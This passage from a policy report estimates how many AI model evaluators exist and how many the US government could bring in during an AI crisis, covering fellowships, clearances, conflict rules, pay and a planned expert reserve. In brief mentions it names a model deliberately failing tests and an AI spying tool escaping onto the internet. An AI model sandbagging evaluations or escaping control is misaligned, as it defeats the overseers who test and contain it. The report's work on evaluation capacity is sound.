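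The breakdown by employer is less reliable. MATS surveyed alumni in late 2025 and got 123 responses, mostly from people who had stayed in touch and done well. The results for the most recent cohort show 94% working at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier AI companies. These figures can hardly both refer to main employers, so the survey can't establish how many graduates become evaluators at companies and how many go elsewhere.

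Companies also run their own programmes. Anthropic's fellows spend four months doing research with its staff. More than 40% of the first cohort then joined the company, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, a page that reproduces details of the programme. Such programmes give people experience that is hard to get elsewhere, but much of the benefit goes to the company that trained them.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* criticises the evidence that fellowships bring people into the field. It notes that MATS's survey had a 46% response rate and no comparison group, and that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Those alumni might have entered AI safety anyway. This matters more to a donor deciding whether to fund a programme than to someone counting evaluators, since people who would have learned the skills anyway still have them.

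Application numbers are a poor guide to the supply of evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, reports over 3,700 applications to its fellowship in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* is part-time, with a $5,000 stipend, and its fellows develop a policy proposal and try to get officials to adopt it. One proposal is for federally funded research centres to check models against the government's classified hacking test. Writing that proposal requires knowledge of procurement rules and agencies, but not of how to run the test.

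Adding the 3,700 applications to the 2,200 at MATS would also count some people twice. An application to MATS takes only an hour or two, so people serious about changing career can apply to several programmes. The figures are good evidence that many people want to work on AI safety, but weak evidence of how many could do the work.

### Can evaluators learn the job quickly?

Some argue that talent is plentiful but the field fails to train or hire it. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* reports that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs may attract five or fewer. This evidence is anecdotal, and METR's trouble filling its posts suggests that employers disagree about what "qualified" means.

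MATS's selection data provide better support. Its coding test predicted whom the programme would accept but not how highly mentors later rated them. All the application data together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. The predictions were weak partly because MATS has ratings only for people it accepted, and differences among strong candidates are hard to predict. Even so, MATS rejects about 95% of its applicants, and with such weak evidence it must turn away many who would have done well.

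The opposing view is that the scarce skills come from experience. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described plenty of talented juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Employers therefore looked for people who could work independently from the start. Some also thought three-month fellowships were too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision.

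AI is making this problem worse. The interviewees said senior engineers get much more out of AI coding agents than juniors do, because they notice and correct bad work that juniors often accept. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. If AI agents take over the routine parts of testing, trainees will have fewer simple tasks to develop their judgement on.

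Some work also happens only inside frontier companies. MATS gives the example of adding a safety measure to a commercial model without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, which nobody can study properly from outside. Companies usually fill such jobs internally. But in the same report, MATS says that expertise in evaluating language models can get an outsider a research job, which suggests that people can learn at least part of evaluation elsewhere.

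Apollo Research is the best example of an evaluation organisation with roots in a training programme. MATS alumni co-founded it in 2023, and two years later it had 19 full-time-equivalent staff. Their success suggests that people can evaluate frontier models without having worked for the companies that develop them, although Apollo's founders may have been exceptional.

The disagreement shrinks when evaluation is divided into tasks. Someone who can already program and run experiments can practise elicitation on a model that anyone can download, and can learn an existing testing tool in weeks. It takes longer to learn to judge whether a surprising score reflects the model's ability, a flaw in the test or the model failing deliberately, because that requires having seen many tests go wrong. Some tasks also require training records or unreleased models, and no course outside the companies can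 provide access to those.

The number of supervisors limits how fast trainees can acquire that judgement. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows in each cohort, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. At the same ratio, METR's 27 technical staff could take on 32 trainees, but all 27 would have to give up some testing time. A large intake would therefore reduce the field's capacity at first, a serious drawback in an emergency.

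Many recent fellows still belong in the wide pool because they could run and debug tests under supervision after a few weeks. If a fifth of the 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 have suitable technical skills, that is 400 to 500 people. Universities might add 300, and Chaver's infrastructure security count about 120, although some people belong to more than one of these groups. A reasonable estimate is that 500 to 1,000 people could help evaluate a frontier model but don't do so for a living. Only a small minority of them could lead an evaluation.

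## How many outside experts the US government could call on in a crisis

In an emergency involving AI, the US government couldn't use most of the world's potential evaluators. Many live abroad or aren't American citizens, few hold a security clearance, and nearly all have employers who would want them at the same time. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report on "AI security talent" by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues that LawAI helped to publish, is the fullest attempt to work out who is left. In the report, a surge means bringing in outside experts for days, weeks or perhaps a few months before they return to their usual jobs.

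### Where the experts work

The researchers interviewed current and former officials, consulted experts outside government and searched public information. They considered only US citizens, because a national security crisis often involves classified material and only citizens can get a security clearance.

LawAI describes what each sector could contribute but doesn't estimate how many people that would be, for three reasons. Its interviews indicated that the government has no full database of its own cleared AI security experts. Companies are reluctant to describe their teams, and people change jobs so often that a count could be out of date within a few months.

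| Sector | What it offers | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | Nearly every relevant skill, and experience with the newest models | Many foreign nationals, company shares, very high pay |
| Large technology companies | Security specialists, more of them US citizens | Company shares, high pay |
| Start-ups | Knowledge of particular products, such as military drones | Company shares |
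| Federally funded research centres | Many cleared citizens and existing government contracts | Too few people to meet the need alone |
| Universities | Deep theory and fewer financial ties | Many foreign nationals, little experience of urgent work |
| Nonprofits | Specialised skills and a public-interest ethos | Small numbers |
| Independent researchers | Flexibility and a few rare specialities | Hiring rules that favour advanced degrees |

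The federally funded centres are private organisations that do research mainly for the government. LawAI considers these centres, among which it names RAND, MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the easiest source of help in the near term. But the people who are easiest to bring in often aren't those who know the newest models best. An Anthropic evaluator who has tested several unreleased models might take months to bring in, compared with days for a cleared MITRE engineer who has tested none.

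### Citizenship and clearance

An American agency can most easily call on people who already live in the United States. In McAleese's list of academic AI safety groups, American universities have 81% of the full-time equivalents. The American share of the wide pool is probably lower, since London has many evaluators and his list seems to undercount researchers in China.

Many of those who do live in the country aren't citizens. According to a White House report cited by LawAI, non-citizens received 59% of the AI-related PhDs that American institutions awarded in 2022. The remaining 41% is only a rough estimate of the share of evaluators who are citizens, because many evaluators have no PhD and some foreign graduates later become citizens. The share may also be higher at nonprofits, which have more difficulty sponsoring visas, and in security teams that work on government contracts.

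Agencies can sometimes give non-citizens limited access to classified information, and one hiring rule lets agencies employ a non-citizen when they can't find a qualified citizen. Neither route is likely to bring in many people during an emergency.

Getting a security clearance is the slowest step. According to LawAI, a Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely guarded intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more, because investigators have to interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and colleagues. A provisional clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict its holders so heavily that they can do little useful work.

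Even people who already have a clearance can wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it. Contractors need a new clearance if they haven't had access to classified information for more than 24 months. Past drug use can also be a problem, particularly for applicants from Silicon Valley. Some agencies tolerate almost none, while others overlook anything that happened several years ago.

Nobody appears to have published the share of evaluators who hold a security clearance, but Small Wars Journal (2026) describes cleared Anthropic engineers working with the National Security Agency (NSA) to evaluate frontier models and make them harder to attack. This arrangement shows that a company and an intelligence agency can overcome these obstacles when they have time to prepare.

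### Shares, employers and pay

Federal criminal law bars government employees from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. Those finances include company shares, even share awards they can't yet sell. An OpenAI researcher with such awards couldn't easily help the government decide whether to restrict an OpenAI model. The same researcher might be free to help with an attack that involved a Chinese model, although a government ethics lawyer would have to decide whether OpenAI stood to gain. The number of people with a disqualifying conflict therefore depends on whose model caused the crisis, and the people who know that model best are the most likely to have a conflict.

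Agencies can ease some of the other conflict-of-interest rules by making someone a Special Government Employee, a status for people expected to work no more than 130 days in a year. Any number of people can have this status. Between 2005 and 2014, the government had an average of about 2,000 Special Government Employees a year, not counting those on federal boards. That is more than the likely number of potential evaluators outside government.

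Rules about what people may do after working for the government could still deter some experts. Someone who works on a case for the government can never represent anyone else before the government on the same case. MIT's lawyers interpret this so cautiously that they tell staff not to work on the case at all after returning to the university. An independent evaluator who investigated an incident for the government might worry that they couldn't work on it again afterwards.

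These personal restrictions mostly don't apply to contractors, so a company's evaluators could help as contractors instead of as temporary officials. But they couldn't make decisions on the government's behalf, and the agency would still have to stop their employer from gaining an unfair advantage in later contracts.

The employer also has to agree to release the expert. LawAI expects companies and research organisations to resist when a crisis makes the same expertise valuable to them. One interviewee said academics can have trouble getting leave for government work even in ordinary times. Agreements made in advance may not solve this, because under the main scheme for borrowing staff from universities and nonprofits, the lender can end the arrangement at any time. But a company whose model caused the emergency may want its staff involved in the response, to fix the problem and to limit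 damage to its reputation.

Pay is less of an obstacle for short periods than it looks. Under the usual rule for experts and consultants, an agency can't pay more than the top base rate on the normal federal scale, which was about $163,000 a year in 2025. METR's research salaries run from $250,000 to $450,000, and LawAI puts the pay of top researchers at frontier companies at seven or even eight figures. The table shows how much someone would lose by taking the federal rate, assuming 260 working days a year.

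| Usual salary | Loss over ten working days | Loss over six months |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $3,300 | $43,500 |
| $450,000 | $11,000 | $143,500 |
| $2 million | $71,000 | $918,500 |

Many people would accept the first column for a cause they cared about, but the second would deter most of them. However, Special Government Employees may keep their salary from an outside employer while they serve, so pay is not a problem if the employer agrees to release them and keep paying them. The 130-day limit allows 26 five-day weeks, or six months of full-time work.

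Experts must also be willing to serve. Interviewees suggested that they might value the chance to serve, the experience and the contacts. But a number of researchers at frontier AI companies told LawAI that they would be less likely to join a programme run by the Department of Homeland Security, because of its reputation for bureaucracy and their objections to its work. Willingness therefore depends on which agency runs the programme, and a survey about working for "the government" in general wouldn't measure it well.

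Finally, the government has to complete its own paperwork. The scheme for borrowing staff typically takes three to six months and excludes independent researchers and for-profit companies, which employ between a seventh and half of the AI safety field, depending on the estimate. An emergency hiring rule covers nearly everyone and might bring people in within days or a couple of weeks. But nobody can serve under it for more than 60 days in a year, so keeping ten posts filled for six months would take about 30 people. Agencies can order work under an existing contract within weeks, or one to two months at most, but a new contract often takes several months.

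### Multiplying the filters

A simple way to estimate the reachable pool is to start with the wide pool and remove the people who fail each test:

reachable pool = wide pool × share passing the first filter × share passing the second × ...

The wide pool might be 600 to 1,300 people worldwide, excluding those who already work for a government. Universities, training programmes and security research might supply 500 to 1,000 people who don't test models for a living. The independent organisations have perhaps 50 to 150 evaluators. The figure for the companies, another 50 to 150, is an assumption because most of their evaluators haven't been counted.

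Only two of the percentages below come from published figures, and neither figure describes evaluators in particular. The others are assumptions.

| Filter | One week, low | One week, high | Six months, low | Six months, high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide pool outside government | 600 | 1,300 | 600 | 1,300 | Estimates above |
| Lives in the United States | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% | High from McAleese's academic groups, low assumed |
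| Is a US citizen | 41% | 60% | 41% | 60% | Low from new PhDs (LawAI), high assumed |
| Has a usable clearance by then | 5% | 15% | 40% | 80% | Assumed |
| Has no disqualifying conflict | 60% | 80% | 70% | 90% | Assumed |
| Employer agrees | 30% | 60% | 50% | 80% | Assumed |
| Is willing, at the pay on offer | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% | Assumed |
| **Reachable pool** | **Fewer than 1** | **31** | **8** | **252** | |

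So the government might reach between zero and 31 people in a week, and between 8 and about 250 in six months. The extremes are unlikely because they require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. The geometric mean, a sensible midpoint for estimates made by multiplying, is about 4 people for one week and 46 for six months.

The one-week figures also assume that the government has its paperwork ready. Issuing badges, computers and accounts alone normally takes a few weeks. Without preparation, probably only people already working under a government contract could start within a week, and the number could be close to zero even if dozens of qualified people volunteered.

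Secrecy greatly reduces the number of experts available. If the work involves no classified information and the government is willing to use foreigners, the citizenship and clearance rows no longer apply, and the one-week range rises to between 26 and about 350 people. Much of the testing in a crisis might not require classified information. If a model that anyone can use proves unexpectedly good at hacking, uncleared evaluators could test it at their own desks while a small cleared group compared the results with intelligence about real attackers. Dividing the work this way would probably add more people in the first week than any change to the clearance process.

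### Why multiplying is unsafe

The same people tend to fail several filters, but the table treats each filter as if it removed people at random. An evaluator at a frontier company is more likely than one at a university to own shares in an AI company, earn far more than the federal rate and have an employer who can't spare them.

Suppose 100 cleared citizens could help, half of them at AI companies and half elsewhere. Each company employee has a 20% chance of passing the conflict test, a 20% chance of getting released and a 20% chance of accepting the pay. For everyone else the chance is 80% each time. On average, half the group passes each filter, so multiplying gives

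100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 people

Working out the two halves separately gives

50 × 0.2³ + 50 × 0.8³ = 0.4 + 25.6 = 26 people

Multiplying the averages counts only half of the people available. It also doesn't show that nearly all of the 26 work outside the companies. A government that got the right number of people this way might still have nobody who had seen how the model was trained.

The result can also be too high if the groups meeting each requirement overlap less than expected. Suppose 20 people in a group of 100 hold a clearance and 50 can leave their current work, which suggests that 10 meet both requirements. But people usually hold clearances because they work on something secret, and that work may become more urgent in a crisis. If 16 of the 20 can't leave it, only four are available.

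The correct method is to estimate each share only among people who have passed the earlier filters:

reachable pool = N × P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × ...

Here N is the wide pool, and P(B, given A) is the share of people passing filter A who also pass filter B. The clearance row already works this way, because it applies only to citizens. Using the share of all evaluators with a clearance would count citizenship twice. To do the same for the other rows, a survey would have to ask each named person about their shareholdings, employer and clearance together. Such a survey would be far more useful than better averages.

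The government may also have too few evaluators to supervise 252 outsiders, the highest six-month figure. White House guidance requires agencies that use contractors for critical work to have enough in-house expertise to check it. Outside experts on temporary appointments can lead projects but can't supervise federal staff. If the 15 to 20 people who test models at the Commerce Department's testing centre could each oversee three outsiders, they could handle 45 to 60. The NSA and the national laboratories could supervise more, but nobody outside government knows how many.

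### The reserve that Trump ordered

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps of experts whom the government would clear and train before any crisis. They would keep their normal jobs until it called them. Members would already have completed the slowest steps, which are getting clearances, passing conflict checks and setting up computer accounts. The government would then mainly need to check whether they were free and whether their employers still agreed.

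President Trump ordered something similar in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told the director of the Office of Personnel Management to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve within 120 days. Its members would come from outside government and help with AI-related national security problems when needed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the deadline was 3 October 2026.

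That wording commits the government to very little, since a planning meeting would arguably satisfy it. The memorandum sets no size, membership rules, pay rates or starting date, and nobody appears to have published any since. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds only that members would be "top non-governmental experts". The law firm Crowell & Moring takes this to mean people from the private sector, but that phrase would also cover academics and nonprofit staff. It isn't clear whether members would need to be citizens, or whether evaluators would have priority over experts in, say, using AI to analyse satellite images.

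Small Wars Journal calls the idea "novel and untested" and expects clearance times to be one of the practical difficulties. Money could be another, because everything in the memorandum depends on available funds. OPM can create a special hiring rule for reservists without waiting for Congress, but Congress would have to act before the government could offer higher pay than the normal rules allow.

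The choice of agencies may also affect recruitment. OPM leads the work but must coordinate with the Secretary of Homeland Security, and some of the company researchers who spoke to LawAI were put off by that department. They might not mind if Homeland Security only helped with planning, but if it ran the reserve, the government could lose some of the people with the most recent experience of frontier models.

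Another part of the memorandum could shrink the pool. Trump told national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year at a time, including for testing. A company that lost its contracts might still let employees join the reserve as individuals, but the government would find it harder to bring in a team used to working together.

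### Similar schemes

The US Tech Force, which OPM's director launched, is larger but has a different purpose. According to OPM, it aims to modernise the government's technology at agencies including the tax service and the agency that runs Medicare. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes it as a two-year programme with companies including OpenAI and Meta that sends teams of software engineers into government. An engineer rebuilding a tax system could perhaps move to an evaluation in an emergency, and would already have a badge and a computer. But nobody chose these engineers for their ability to test frontier models, and they aren't on call.

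Horizon, which places technical experts in government offices, has an AI Rapid Response Fellowship. Someone already in the right office when a crisis begins can help the same day, whereas a reservist has to travel, hand over other work and learn who is in charge. But a placement gives the office only one person. For rare specialities, a reserve would have the same advantage as the EU's panel of outside experts.

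In September 2026 Trump also suggested creating an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, the newest branch of the US military. He offered few details about its mission, authority or place in government (Graham, 2026, *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?*). If it became a military service, it would presumably need permanent staff, and would compete for evaluators with the Commerce Department's testing centre and the reserve.

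### Would a small reserve be enough?

There is a good argument that the government needs only a few dozen people, provided they are ready. If it recruited 50 reservists and 60% of them answered a call, it would have 30 people within days, about as many as the most optimistic one-week estimate above. It would also know in advance what each of them could do.

A reserve of that size would be cheap. LawAI puts the typical cost of a first Top Secret clearance at a little over $5,000, so clearing all 50 people would cost about $250,000. It also suggests joint exercises, perhaps twice a year. If each lasted five days and the government paid the top federal base rate, the reservists' time would cost about $313,000 a year. An office to run the reserve would cost more than the clearances or the exercises, but the total would still be small compared with the $27 million that the National Institute of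 Standards and Technology requested for its testing centre.

Thirty people who have practised together may also be more useful than 100 who haven't. Former officials warned LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to coordination failures, because members come from different organisations and may not know who is in charge. Only three people carried out METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, though they had the help of a great deal of AI computing. Ten reservists could form three teams of that size, with one person coordinating them, and look into several parts of an incident at once.

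The opposing argument is that many organisations would want these people at the same time. LawAI outlines seven possible crises, including the theft of a model that can help design pathogens, an AI spying tool that escapes onto the internet and a back door in software that protects the power grid. The skills needed vary, but all seven crises require people who can evaluate and attack models.

In the power grid case, officials expected a joint task force to include the FBI, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Energy Department, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the emergency management agency FEMA and the electricity regulators. If each of the seven wanted three outside evaluators, they would need 21. The company that made the software would also be looking for help, and its competitors would want to check their own models for the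 same back door. If foreign power companies used the software, other governments would need evaluators too.

A reserve would help the American agencies share evaluators instead of competing for them, but it wouldn't create more evaluators. Many of its members would probably come from organisations that were already helping. METR, for example, has 27 technical staff and works with the British and European testing bodies. If ten of them joined the reserve and the US government called them all up, METR would lose 37% of its technical staff just when those bodies might ask it for help.

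The two arguments apply to different emergencies. If a single model behaves dangerously inside one company, and the company cooperates, 20 or 30 well-prepared outsiders are probably enough. They are unlikely to be enough if the same flaw turns up in software across many industries and countries, or if a second crisis begins while the first investigation is still going on months later. Recruiting more reservists from METR or Anthropic wouldn't help much in those cases. The government would do better to recruit some reservists from universities and recent training programmes, where more people could leave their work without stopping another evaluation, and to limit how many it takes from any one testing organisation. If the limit were a quarter of technical staff, the government could call on six people from METR.
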